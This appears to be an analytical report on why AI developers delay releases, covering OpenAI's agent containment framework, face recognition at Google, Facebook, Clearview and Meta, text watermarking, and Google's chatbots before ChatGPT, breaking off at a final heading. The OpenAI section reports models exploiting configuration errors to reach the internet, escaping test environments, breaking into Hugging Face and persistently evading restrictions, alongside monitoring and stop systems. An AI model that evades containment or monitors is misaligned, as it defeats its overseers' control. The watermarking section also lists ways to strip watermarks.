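When an alert turns out to be real, the company has to investigate, repair the damage and sometimes tell outsiders. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a standard plan at OpenAI for sorting incidents, finding their causes and reporting them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models that only its staff use.

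An incident can disrupt development for much longer than it takes to detect, as happened at OpenAI in September 2026. A research model exploited a configuration error during training and got limited internet access. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that a person started checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, losing about eleven days of work on them.

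Customer support is harder to price because none of these accounts includes a figure for it, but Operator's early error rate allows a rough guess. If safeguards cut a rate of five serious mistakes per 100 tasks by 90%, one task in 200 would still go badly wrong. A service that handled a million tasks a day would make 5,000 such mistakes. At 20 minutes of staff time each, they would occupy more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Newer agents should make fewer mistakes and not everyone complains, but these cases can also take far longer than 20 minutes, because staff may have to go through a record of everything the agent clicked to find out whether the agent, the user or the website was at fault.

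Outages are also worse for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot user can usually ask again later, but an agent that stops halfway may leave some records changed and others not. BTW Media describes an outage that affected 12 components of OpenAI's programming interface, four of Codex and two of ChatGPT. OpenAI was working on a fix with an outside infrastructure provider that it hadn't named. Some large customers now watch for faults themselves. Salesforce's *Detecting OpenAI AI provider issues in under 10 minutes* describes a system that the business-software company built to monitor its AI suppliers.

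Developers can't easily put a figure on liability either. If an agent orders the wrong goods, the customer, the shop and the developer can all blame one another. Keeping an agent away from customers doesn't remove the legal risk. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) mentions a suit by California over at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped test environments. The state wants a court to order better safeguards.

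Agents can work while their users sleep. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it, while an agent running continuously would work all 168, more than eight times as long. Users can also run several agents at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents all day, often in concurrent sessions.

Flat-rate subscriptions can't easily absorb this. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits, partly because a few subscribers were running Claude Code around the clock. One had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. As with Fable 5, customers who pay by the token don't cause the same problem.

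### What OpenAI now requires of its own agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). OpenAI tightened its rules afterwards, and wrote in August that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was moving resources into safety.

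In November, OpenAI described the new system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model passes through three stages, and OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before each move.

| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sealed environments without live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | Everyday work, with access to the internet, Slack and source code | The model's trained behaviour, filters and monitoring |
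| Public release | Customers' own tasks | The model's trained behaviour, filters and investigations after the event |

During research, OpenAI surrounds a model with several barriers, so that one failure shouldn't let it out. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break through these barriers. Monitors cover all activity by frontier research models. If one of them gets online, its job stops without anyone having to step in, and the security team receives an alert.

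OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate system that can stop any research job, halting a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works on the servers that run the models, so a researcher's program doesn't need its own stop button. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. This is a sensible precaution, but a fault in the safety system can therefore interrupt research across the company, so OpenAI has to keep another system running day and night.

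A faster stop also helps only after a person or an automatic rule has decided to use it. In September a person was looking at the problem within about 18 minutes, yet the work went on for more than two hours. Control Room can shorten only the time it takes to carry out a stop, and the delay may have been in deciding to make one.

A model that OpenAI staff use for everyday work can affect the systems the company runs on. Before allowing this use, OpenAI therefore tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether monitors can detect unsafe behaviour. Some of these tests replay past work in Codex. Staff who use Codex are generally expected to leave automatic review on, and monitors look especially for signs that a model is sending confidential data outside the company.

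The reviews can delay products. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company's paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it, though it describes a complete safety argument as a goal.

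Most companies that buy agents couldn't do all of this themselves, and they may not need to, since an agent that sorts invoices is much easier to contain than a research model with a large computing budget. But a customer that connects a strong agent to its email, code and payment systems has to do some of the same supervision, so it will pay less for the agent. Operating costs can therefore discourage a release even when the customer bears them, because they reduce $R$ as well as adding to $S$.

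### A cost to engineer away, or an unready capability?

Some caution about autonomy is plainly wasteful. In OpenAI's illustration, the reviewing agent approved 99% of the actions that would otherwise have interrupted a person. Trębacz and colleagues also argue that constant interruptions make people less safe, because frustrated users switch to a mode with no restrictions. Anthropic also opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action. Both companies sell coding agents and benefit from heavier use, but the point about frustrated users is convincing.

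The approval rate doesn't show that automatic review is safe, though. Some of the 713 approved actions may have been mistakes, and OpenAI claims only that the system catches "many" of the actions people would want stopped. Good standards for testing such monitors are also hard to find. OpenAI reported that its earlier monitor had caught everything its employees independently flagged, but a commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a forum post about that work, pointed out that this is a low bar. A better test would use attacks designed to evade the monitor.

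The evidence that some agents weren't ready is stronger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for very long periods, which had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. During limited use by staff, it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't caught, and OpenAI withdrew access. The model often kept looking for ways around restrictions, whereas earlier models usually stopped when they met one.

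A series of steps can add up to something forbidden even if each step looks harmless, so approving actions one at a time would not have been enough. OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. It had also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, and it trained the model to do better. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions when OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, and the ones they missed were minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

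People disagreed about how reassuring this was. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought it was a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular tool even though this slowed its own research. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, warned that a company patching one problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb". The worry is that patches remove the failures people have noticed but leave the underlying tendency in place.

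A few weeks of good behaviour among a limited group of staff can't settle whether the repairs worked, particularly as a research model got onto the internet again that September. But poor memory for instructions is an ordinary defect, and training the model to remember them addresses a cause of the trouble rather than just hiding symptoms.

The right answer probably depends on the work. For a coding agent in a sandbox, where a person can test the result and undo most mistakes, the remaining caution is mostly a burden, and automatic review is already reducing it. The problem was more basic for agents that run for days with access to important systems. When OpenAI withdrew its long-running model, it had not yet built the tests and monitors that would catch the model's failures, so even free computing and unlimited support staff wouldn't have made the model fit for release.

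## Face recognition and text watermarking: withheld for fear of the public reaction

Google and Facebook both built software that could identify people by their faces, and neither let the public use it. OpenAI built a way to watermark ChatGPT's writing so that a detector could recognise it, and held that back too. None of these tools needed much computation, so they show more clearly than heavy search or Claude Mythos Preview that fear of a bad reaction can lead a company to withhold a tool even when cost isn't a problem.

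A face-recognition system finds a face in a picture, crops it and turns it into a list of numbers called a *faceprint*. Two photos of the same person should produce similar lists, so the system identifies a stranger by finding the closest match among faceprints already linked to names. These searches are cheap even on a huge scale. In a talk published by UVA Law, the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill described PimEyes, a public site that searches about 2.5 billion photos. It charges $30 a month for up to 25 searches a day, or 4 cents a search for a subscriber who uses them all.

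### What Google and Facebook kept back

Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told a conference on 31 May 2011 that Google had developed face recognition but "withheld it", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* He thought people could use it in very bad ways as well as very good ones. Earlier that month, he had said that building a database of faces would be "crossing the creepy line", according to *Google: Facial Recognition Too Creepy for Us* (Spak, 2011).

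Accounts of the tool differ. A news story reproduced by Free Article Hub (2011) describes an opt-in database for a phone app called Google Goggles. But the Star Tribune quotes Schmidt describing a system that could name the people in a room. It had a 50% chance of identifying someone who faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures online, and Schmidt thought everyone had that many. An opt-in app would have identified only people who joined, so these may have been two versions of the project. Schmidt didn't say how often the system gave the wrong name. If it often did, the version that worked on strangers wasn't ready to sell.

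Facebook employees had a working face recognition app by 2016. When they pointed a phone at a colleague, the screen would show a message such as "You are friends", according to Vice's *Here’s What Facebook’s Internal Facial Recognition App Looked Like*. Facebook said that the app recognised only employees and any of their friends who had turned on face recognition, and that the company had never meant to release it. Anonymous sources cited by Gizmodo said that one version could identify anyone on Facebook if it had enough data, but the company denied this.

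Andrew Bosworth, who ran Facebook's hardware division, later proposed adding face recognition to its products, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, refused. The Washington Post's *Facebook’s facial recognition decision spurred by regulation, privacy concerns* reports that the company was trying to improve its record on privacy after years of scandal, and that some of its leaders wanted to get ahead of new privacy laws. In 2021 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that year, announced that it would stop using face recognition to tag people in photos and would delete more than a billion faceprints.

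Hill says that both companies considered the technology too dangerous to release, and a stalker could indeed use it to find out where a stranger works. But the accounts from inside Facebook are mostly about how people would react. In a 2021 meeting described by the privacy association IAPP, Bosworth called a tool that could name someone at a dinner party "hugely controversial" and said the company needed to debate it with the public.

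Legal costs gave Facebook another reason for caution. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reports that the company paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit by users in Illinois and later agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion. Much of this anger was about photo tagging, a much milder use of face recognition than identifying strangers in the street.

### Clearview AI had less to lose

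Other companies were less cautious. By May 2016, a Russian app could identify a stranger on a bus from a phone photo, and Fortune (2016) reported that men were using it to track women. Clearview AI, a small New York company, launched an app in 2017, according to the Harvard Gazette (2023). Clearview had copied billions of photos from the public internet, including Facebook, and sold searches mainly to the police.

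Clearview's main founder, Hoan Ton-That, had previously made phone quizzes and an app called Trump Hair. He could build on research and software that others had published, so Google's decision to keep its own tool private did little to stop him. Hill calls Clearview's advantage "ethical arbitrage", meaning it was willing to sell what larger companies wouldn't.

The release rule helps explain why. Clearview had almost no customers or reputation to lose in a scandal, and it had much more to gain relative to its size. Hill mentions a $1 million contract with the Department of Homeland Security, which would matter a great deal to a start-up but hardly at all to Facebook, whose two settlements totaled $2.05 billion.

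Clearview still worried about publicity and kept its product secret from the public. When Hill asked police officers to run her photo, the company got an alert and told them not to talk to her. The public found out in January 2020. *Your Face Is Not Your Own* (Hill, 2021) describes an immense backlash, in which Facebook, Google, LinkedIn and Venmo demanded that Clearview stop collecting their users' photos.

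Clearview survived, and its database grew from 3 billion faces in 2019 to 40 billion by the time of Hill's talk. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a prototype that could follow a face search with automated research into the person's background and associates. The company still faces legal risk. It is fighting a British fine and argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

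The large companies withheld their own tools despite Clearview's success. Facebook closed its photo-tagging system after the Clearview scandal, and OpenAI limited a similar ability in 2023. GPT-4 could recognise some public figures in photographs, but OpenAI trained it to refuse to identify them. In the safety report for the image-reading version, OpenAI said the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people in its tests.

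The New York Times reported at the time that OpenAI was worried about a public backlash and about laws in Illinois and Europe that require consent for face recognition. The limit made the model less useful to blind people who were using it through an app called Be My Eyes. One of them, Jonathan Mosen, had enjoyed hearing descriptions of people's faces until the app began to hide them.

### Meta's smart glasses

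Meta has since come much closer to releasing face recognition. It sells Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses with built-in cameras, and in February 2026 The New York Times reported that it planned a feature called Name Tag to tell wearers who they were looking at. Pixel Envy's *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses* quotes the report's account of an internal memo from May 2025, in which Meta planned to launch the feature in a "dynamic political environment", when it expected the groups most likely to attack it to be busy elsewhere.

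The memo is unusually direct evidence that reputation was the binding constraint, at least by then. Meta was waiting for a time when fewer critics would be paying attention, which would lower the expected damage ($D$ in the release rule), rather than for cheaper chips or a better model. Meta acknowledged "safety and privacy risks" in the memo, according to The Independent's *Meta plans to add facial recognition software to its glasses*, but this timing would not reduce risks such as stalking.

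Meta had also planned to offer the feature first at a conference for blind people, but didn't. Pixel Envy found the plan cynical. It may have been, but the complaints about Be My Eyes show that blind people can have good reasons to want such a tool.

It isn't clear how many people the glasses would have recognised. Meta considered limiting recognition to a wearer's contacts or extending it to anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram. Two people familiar with the plans told The New York Times that the feature wouldn't recognise everyone. But Instagram has over three billion users, so the broader option could have covered many of the strangers a wearer met.

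Meta put face recognition software on customers' phones but never turned it on. In June 2026 WIRED found that Meta had been adding the code since January to an app with more than 50 million downloads. Three small models on the phone could detect a face, crop it and make a faceprint, which the app would compare with others stored on the phone. Doing this on the phone would have saved Meta most of the computing cost. Cooper Quintin, a security researcher who checked the findings, said the feature seemed "nearly ready to go".

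Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that "the feature does not exist", and Bosworth, by then chief technology officer, called the reporting dishonest. WIRED examined the next version and found that Meta had removed almost all of the code the day after the report appeared. Meta had said it hadn't made a final decision about face recognition, which could be true even if it had already built most of the feature.

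Meta was also testing outside software. WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* describes a licence from Rank One Computing, which sells to the police and the US military. The licence allowed up to 10 million faceprints, enough for about a third of one percent of Instagram's users, so it looks more suited to a prototype than to the broadest version of the product.

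As of September 2026, Meta still hadn't released the feature. That month, two families sued Meta over software that AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* called "unreleased". Meta also announced new glasses without cameras, which Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) describes as Meta's answer to privacy concerns. In October, two senators sent Zuckerberg a letter accusing Meta of selling a product "tailor-made for invading the privacy" of users and bystanders, according to *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026).

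### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers can't see but a detector can find. It works because a language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next token. The model gives each one a probability, and the software picks among them at random. A watermark makes that choice depend partly on a secret key.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple watermarking method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. The division changes at every step and looks random to anyone without the key, so the model doesn't consistently favour particular words.

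A detector with the key can recreate the divisions and count the green tokens. Ordinary text should be about half green. If a passage has $T$ tokens, of which $g$ are green, the detector calculates

$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}},$$

which is how far the count is from one half, measured in standard deviations. A 200-token passage with 140 green tokens has a $z$ of about 5.7. A person writing without the model would have less than a one-in-ten-million chance of getting that many.

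Watermarks are much harder to detect in short passages. If 14 of 20 tokens are green, the share is the same, but this would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The method also works badly on text with only one natural wording, such as a famous quotation or a line of code, because the software has few words to choose from.

Making green tokens more likely can slightly distort the writing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked on watermarking at OpenAI from 2022, found a way to avoid this. The key gives each possible token $i$ a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of

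$$r_i^{1/p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 60% and "large" 40%, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.7. The values are 0.31 and 0.41, so the software writes "large". With other keys it would write "big" 60% of the time, exactly as the model intended. The detector looks for text whose tokens have suspiciously high values of $r$.

Both methods add almost no computation, because neither requires a bigger model or longer answers, and the detector doesn't have to run the model.

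### Why OpenAI held its watermark back

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI's text watermarking tool had been ready for about a year. According to internal documents, it was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough text. Teachers badly wanted a way to detect AI-written text, and OpenAI's previous attempt, a classifier that guessed from writing style, had failed. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023, after it had caught only 26% of AI-written text in tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing.

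OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, and nearly 30% said they would use it less if OpenAI added watermarks and a rival didn't. In a separate worldwide survey, people supported the idea of a detection tool by four to one. The tool would mostly have helped teachers, editors and readers, but watermarking could have lost OpenAI customers.

The 30% figure probably overstates the loss. People often say in surveys that they'll give up a product and then keep using it, and "less" might mean only a little less. Still, a company competing for users could reasonably worry about losing even a tenth of that number.

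OpenAI gave other reasons in public. It said that the watermark could survive light paraphrasing, but that people could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between words and then deleting the characters. This is a real weakness, but a student in a hurry may not bother with any of these steps. A tool that catches only careless cheats would still have been useful, provided that teachers didn't treat a clean result as proof of honesty.

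The company also worried about stigmatising people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors that judge style wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. A watermark detector looks for the key's pattern rather than simple vocabulary, so it shouldn't make that mistake. But it would correctly flag text from someone who had asked ChatGPT to tidy up their grammar, and a teacher might then accuse them of cheating.

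Even a low error rate could also lead to many false accusations. The reported 99.9% doesn't show how the errors were divided between missed AI text and wrongly flagged human text. If the detector flagged one honest essay in a thousand, a university that checked 100,000 of them would wrongly suspect 100 people. OpenAI could have reduced this number by requiring a higher $z$, but the detector would then have missed more AI text.

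These are serious objections to how schools might use a detector. OpenAI could have dealt with some of them by giving it only to a few trained users, but that wouldn't have solved the problem found in the survey. The watermark probably counts as withheld, mainly to protect OpenAI's reputation and avoid losing customers, although the company's concern that people could evade it may also have been sincere.

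### Google's watermark and the law

Google took the risk and in 2024 began marking text from its Gemini app with SynthID, which also uses a secret key to influence the choice of tokens. Dathathri and colleagues reported in *Nature* that October on a test of nearly 20 million Gemini answers, in which users rated the watermarked answers about as highly as the others. Google also published the software so that other developers could use it.

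Google's watermarking is strong evidence that the technique was practical for a large chatbot, but it doesn't fully address OpenAI's worry about losing users. People rating an answer couldn't see the watermark, and most teachers couldn't check for it. When Google announced a detector in May 2025, it gave access to early testers and put journalists and researchers on a waiting list. Students fear the detector, so Google could add the watermark with little risk as long as few people could check for it.

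OpenAI said in August 2024 that it was still studying alternatives to watermarking text, including signed metadata, and was prioritizing marking images and sound. By the end of 2025 it hadn't announced a watermark for ChatGPT's text.

Governments have begun to require developers to mark AI-generated text. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires them to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving products already on sale until February 2027. China has required labels on AI-generated text since September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text.

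The EU allows developers to use metadata instead of a watermark in the choice of words. Metadata is attached to a file and avoids false matches if the developer signs it. But it is lost when someone copies a paragraph out of a chat window, as a cheating student would.

### How long this kind of restraint lasts

Google's 2011 decision to withhold face search kept it from the public for five or six years at most, until the Russian app and Clearview appeared. The large companies withheld it for much longer. Facebook had a working app by 2016, but Meta still hadn't released one ten years later. An outsider can therefore remove much of the public's protection even while a large company continues to hold back, and the resulting scandal may make that company more cautious for a while.

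Meta's restraint still protected some anonymity in 2026, even though the underlying technology had been on sale for years. Clearview sells mainly to the police, and PimEyes requires a person to upload a photo and look through the results. Glasses that named strangers automatically would do far more to end anonymity than either service if millions of people wore them.

Only OpenAI can watermark ChatGPT's text, because the watermark has to be added while the model is generating the text. Other companies can sell only detectors that use style to estimate whether a text is AI-generated, and Google's watermark can't identify text from ChatGPT. OpenAI can therefore withhold its watermark for as long as it wants, unless a law requires it to use one.

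Competition also pushes companies to release face recognition but discourages them from watermarking text. When a rival sells face recognition, holding it back is harder to justify, and Google later faced the same pressure over chatbots after ChatGPT appeared. With watermarks, a rival that sells unmarked text can attract users who don't want a teacher to catch them. In OpenAI's survey, the users in question said they would use ChatGPT less specifically if it had watermarks and a rival didn't, so a rule that covers every chatbot would remove most of the threat of losing them. But people could still download a model and run it with the watermark turned off.

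## Google's chatbots before ChatGPT: a fast release after a long delay

Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, almost three years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It never let the public use Meena and allowed only small trials of a stronger successor, LaMDA. Less than four months after ChatGPT launched, Google opened a LaMDA-based chatbot called Bard to people in the US and UK. The case is well documented because people who had worked on the chatbots talked to reporters, and Google's leaders have since given their own accounts.

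### Meena, LaMDA and the requests to release them

Meena began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. It had 2.6 billion weights and was trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), people chatted with Meena and judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "I don't know", for example, makes sense after almost any question but isn't specific. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for people and about 56% for the best of the other chatbots.

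This score came from about 100 short conversations and didn't measure how often Meena was offensive, so it didn't show that the chatbot was fit for the public. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) gave safety and bias as Google's reasons for not offering a demo. It said that Google might share the model with researchers in the coming months, but Google never did.

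Meena's developers had wanted at least a limited release. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. The source is Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project. A Google spokesman said only that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons.

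Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. The team added data and computing power and renamed the chatbot LaMDA. According to the research paper *LaMDA* (2022), the largest version had 137 billion weights, about 50 times as many as Meena. Making the model larger improved its conversation much more than its safety and accuracy, which improved more when the researchers filtered out unsafe replies and let the model look things up.

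Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented LaMDA on 18 May 2021 with two recorded conversations, in which it played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. 9to5Google noted that no Google product used it yet, though the company planned to put it in Search, its Workspace office software and its voice assistant.

De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to let outside researchers try the chatbot, to build it into the voice assistant, and later to offer a public demo. The assistant's developers experimented with LaMDA, but executives wouldn't approve a demo. Pichai asked the pair to stay but didn't promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022.

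The release rule leaves out the staff a developer loses by withholding a product, and for Google this loss was large. Google brought Shazeer back in 2024 through a deal with Character that reportedly cost $2.7 billion. By July 2026 he had left again, this time for OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026).

Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, said that the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference. Lemoine had become convinced that LaMDA was sentient, and said that Google dropped the plan because this claim was causing controversy inside the company. Google has said that his claim of sentience had no merit.

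At the conference, Google instead previewed an app called AI Test Kitchen. Google began admitting small groups of American users on 25 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* describes three guided demos, in which users could have LaMDA describe an imaginary place, break a goal into smaller tasks, or talk about dogs. Restricting the app to these demos reduced the risk that LaMDA's responses would embarrass Google, but it also gave people little reason to keep using the app.

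### From ChatGPT to Bard

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within days. The next week, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, replied that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a start-up and was moving "more conservatively", according to a CNBC report reproduced by Newsio (2022). Pichai and Dean said Google had similar abilities but mistakes would do it more harm, because people have to be able to trust its answers.

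Dean also said that the technology wasn't ready for a broad release. These models make things up, and he gave the hypothetical example of a claim that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. OpenAI's model had the same fault, and Altman warned users that weekend not to rely on ChatGPT for anything important. Launching with that warning would be much more awkward for a search company, whose users expect correct answers, than for a start-up.

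Google's attitude changed within weeks. Executives declared a "code red" that December, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. In January, The New York Times described an internal presentation about a "Green Lane" to speed up approval of AI products. In it, Google said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it took.

On 6 February 2023, Pichai announced Bard and opened it to selected testers (*An important next step on our AI journey*, 2023). In an animation accompanying the announcement, Bard explained discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope for a nine-year-old. It credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004.

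Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion, or 7.7% of its market value, on 8 February after Reuters reported the mistake. Other events probably contributed to the fall. Microsoft had demonstrated a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before, and Google's event in Paris that day had disappointed investors. Alphabet's shares had recovered by the spring. Microsoft's preview also contained factual errors, but its shares didn't fall comparably. Dean seems to have been right that a mistake would hurt Google more than other companies.

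Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, with a waiting list. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, called Bard an experiment and pointed out that it had got a houseplant's scientific name wrong. Google also limited the length of conversations and added a button for checking answers in Search. These measures all made later errors less embarrassing for the company.

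| Date | What Google did | Time from ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2020 | Described Meena | 34 months before |
| 18 May 2021 | Presented LaMDA | 18 months before |
| 25 August 2022 | Began small trials of LaMDA | 14 weeks before |
| 6 February 2023 | Announced Bard | 10 weeks after |
| 21 March 2023 | Opened Bard to the public | 16 weeks after |

### How much of ChatGPT was new

Most of ChatGPT's underlying ability was already on sale before its release. OpenAI had offered its GPT-3 language model to selected developers since 2020, and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. In January 2022 it made InstructGPT, a version trained on human ratings to follow instructions, the default for those customers. ChatGPT was a further-trained version of a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had finished training early that year. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review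 that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year before ChatGPT came out.

By that autumn, the best of these models cost 2 cents per thousand tokens, so a 500-token reply cost a cent. OpenAI wasn't withholding the ability under this report's definition, though few people outside the software industry had tried it.

The chat training was new. OpenAI had people write both sides of sample conversations, then rank alternative replies from the model. This made the model better at answering follow-up questions, admitting mistakes and refusing improper requests. The free web page was also new, and let anyone try the model without writing code or entering a card number.

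OpenAI introduced both changes on the same day, so nobody can measure how much each contributed. Character had offered a chat-trained model on a free website two months earlier, with far less effect. But its chatbots were mainly for role-play, and few people would have used them for practical tasks such as working on a spreadsheet.

OpenAI did have a stronger model that customers couldn't use. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't release it until 14 March 2023, a week before Bard opened. It spent much of those seven months on testing and safety work, so the delay wasn't purely a case of withholding.

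### Image generators

Google was just as cautious with images. It described Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, on 23 May 2022 and another, Parti, a month later. It published papers and sample pictures but did not release the models or a public demo. In the Imagen paper, Google's researchers said they were withholding the model because of the risk of misuse and the biases in pictures and captions collected from the web.

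On 22 August the start-up Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run on a good gaming computer. Five weeks later, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its image generator, DALL·E 2.

Google moved much more slowly. That November, it announced two narrow Imagen demos for AI Test Kitchen. In 2023, it offered Imagen to some business customers and began a trial in Search. Bard's users couldn't make pictures until 1 February 2024, more than 17 months after Stable Diffusion came out. Three weeks later, Google stopped the chatbot, now called Gemini, from making pictures of people because it had produced historically inaccurate ones, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms.

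Image generators weren't much of a threat to Google's main business, since few people would use one instead of a search engine, but ChatGPT could answer many of the questions people put to Google. The difference in Google's response suggests that a rival's launch speeds up a company's own release mainly when it threatens something the company already sells.

### Was LaMDA good enough?

LaMDA had serious faults. Some people who tried tools built on it said the tools recommended restaurants that didn't exist. The novelist Robin Sloan tested a writing assistant that Google had built on LaMDA and didn't find it very useful, according to Fortune (2023). In an April 2026 interview reported by PPC Land, Pichai said that the internal version had been "a lot more toxic" and that Google's standards were perhaps higher than others'.

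But Bard still made things up at release and ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. The model had improved since 2021, but most of the sudden change in those sixteen weeks was probably in what Google was willing to release. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that Google lowered its standards to release Bard, which made some employees uneasy. Google also changed its position on testing. In January, a spokesperson quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) said the company was still testing its technology internally. By March, Hsiao and Collins were calling feedback from more people the "next critical step", much as OpenAI had argued all along.

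Google also could have made LaMDA better sooner. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that Google had underinvested in computing for such models after inventing the Transformer in 2017, and that it had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". Brin was admitting a mistake, while Pichai was defending decisions made as chief executive, so Brin's account is a little more credible. The two accounts don't really conflict, though, because a company that is afraid to release a product has less reason to spend money finishing it.

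### Computing cost and advertising

Running LaMDA for every Google search would have been very expensive. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Morgan Stanley estimated that Google had handled 3.3 trillion searches in 2022 at about a fifth of a cent each. At those rates, using a chatbot for all of them would have added about $59 billion a year, roughly Alphabet's profit for 2022.

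A separate chatbot with limited access would have been cheap. At the same 2 cents an exchange, a trial in which 100,000 people each asked ten questions a day would have cost about $7 million a year. Cost can explain why Google didn't put LaMDA in every search, but not why it refused a small public demo. Cost also affected which model Google released. Pichai said the smaller LaMDA needed much less computing power, so Bard could serve more people.

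Concern about advertising is harder to rule out as a reason for the delay. Search ads brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022, and a chatbot that gives one direct answer leaves less room for ads. People familiar with the company told the Journal that executives worried about both the ad business and Google's reputation. Mollman (2023), in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, reported that Bard's leaders were still telling staff it was "not search" when it was about to launch.

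Under the release rule, a rival can remove this objection. Suppose a chatbot would earn Google $1 billion but draw away $3 billion of search advertising. The revenue it adds, $R$, is minus $2 billion, so Google should hold it back even if it is free to run and never makes a mistake. If a competitor's chatbot will take that $3 billion anyway, Google's chatbot no longer causes the loss, and $R$ becomes plus $1 billion.

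But the threat to advertising can't explain the whole delay. In 2020, Google refused even a limited release of Meena, a chatbot for small talk, though a demo would hardly have drawn people away from Search. Concern about its reputation better explains those early refusals, and Google's leaders gave staff the same reason in December 2022.

### Did ChatGPT cause the release?

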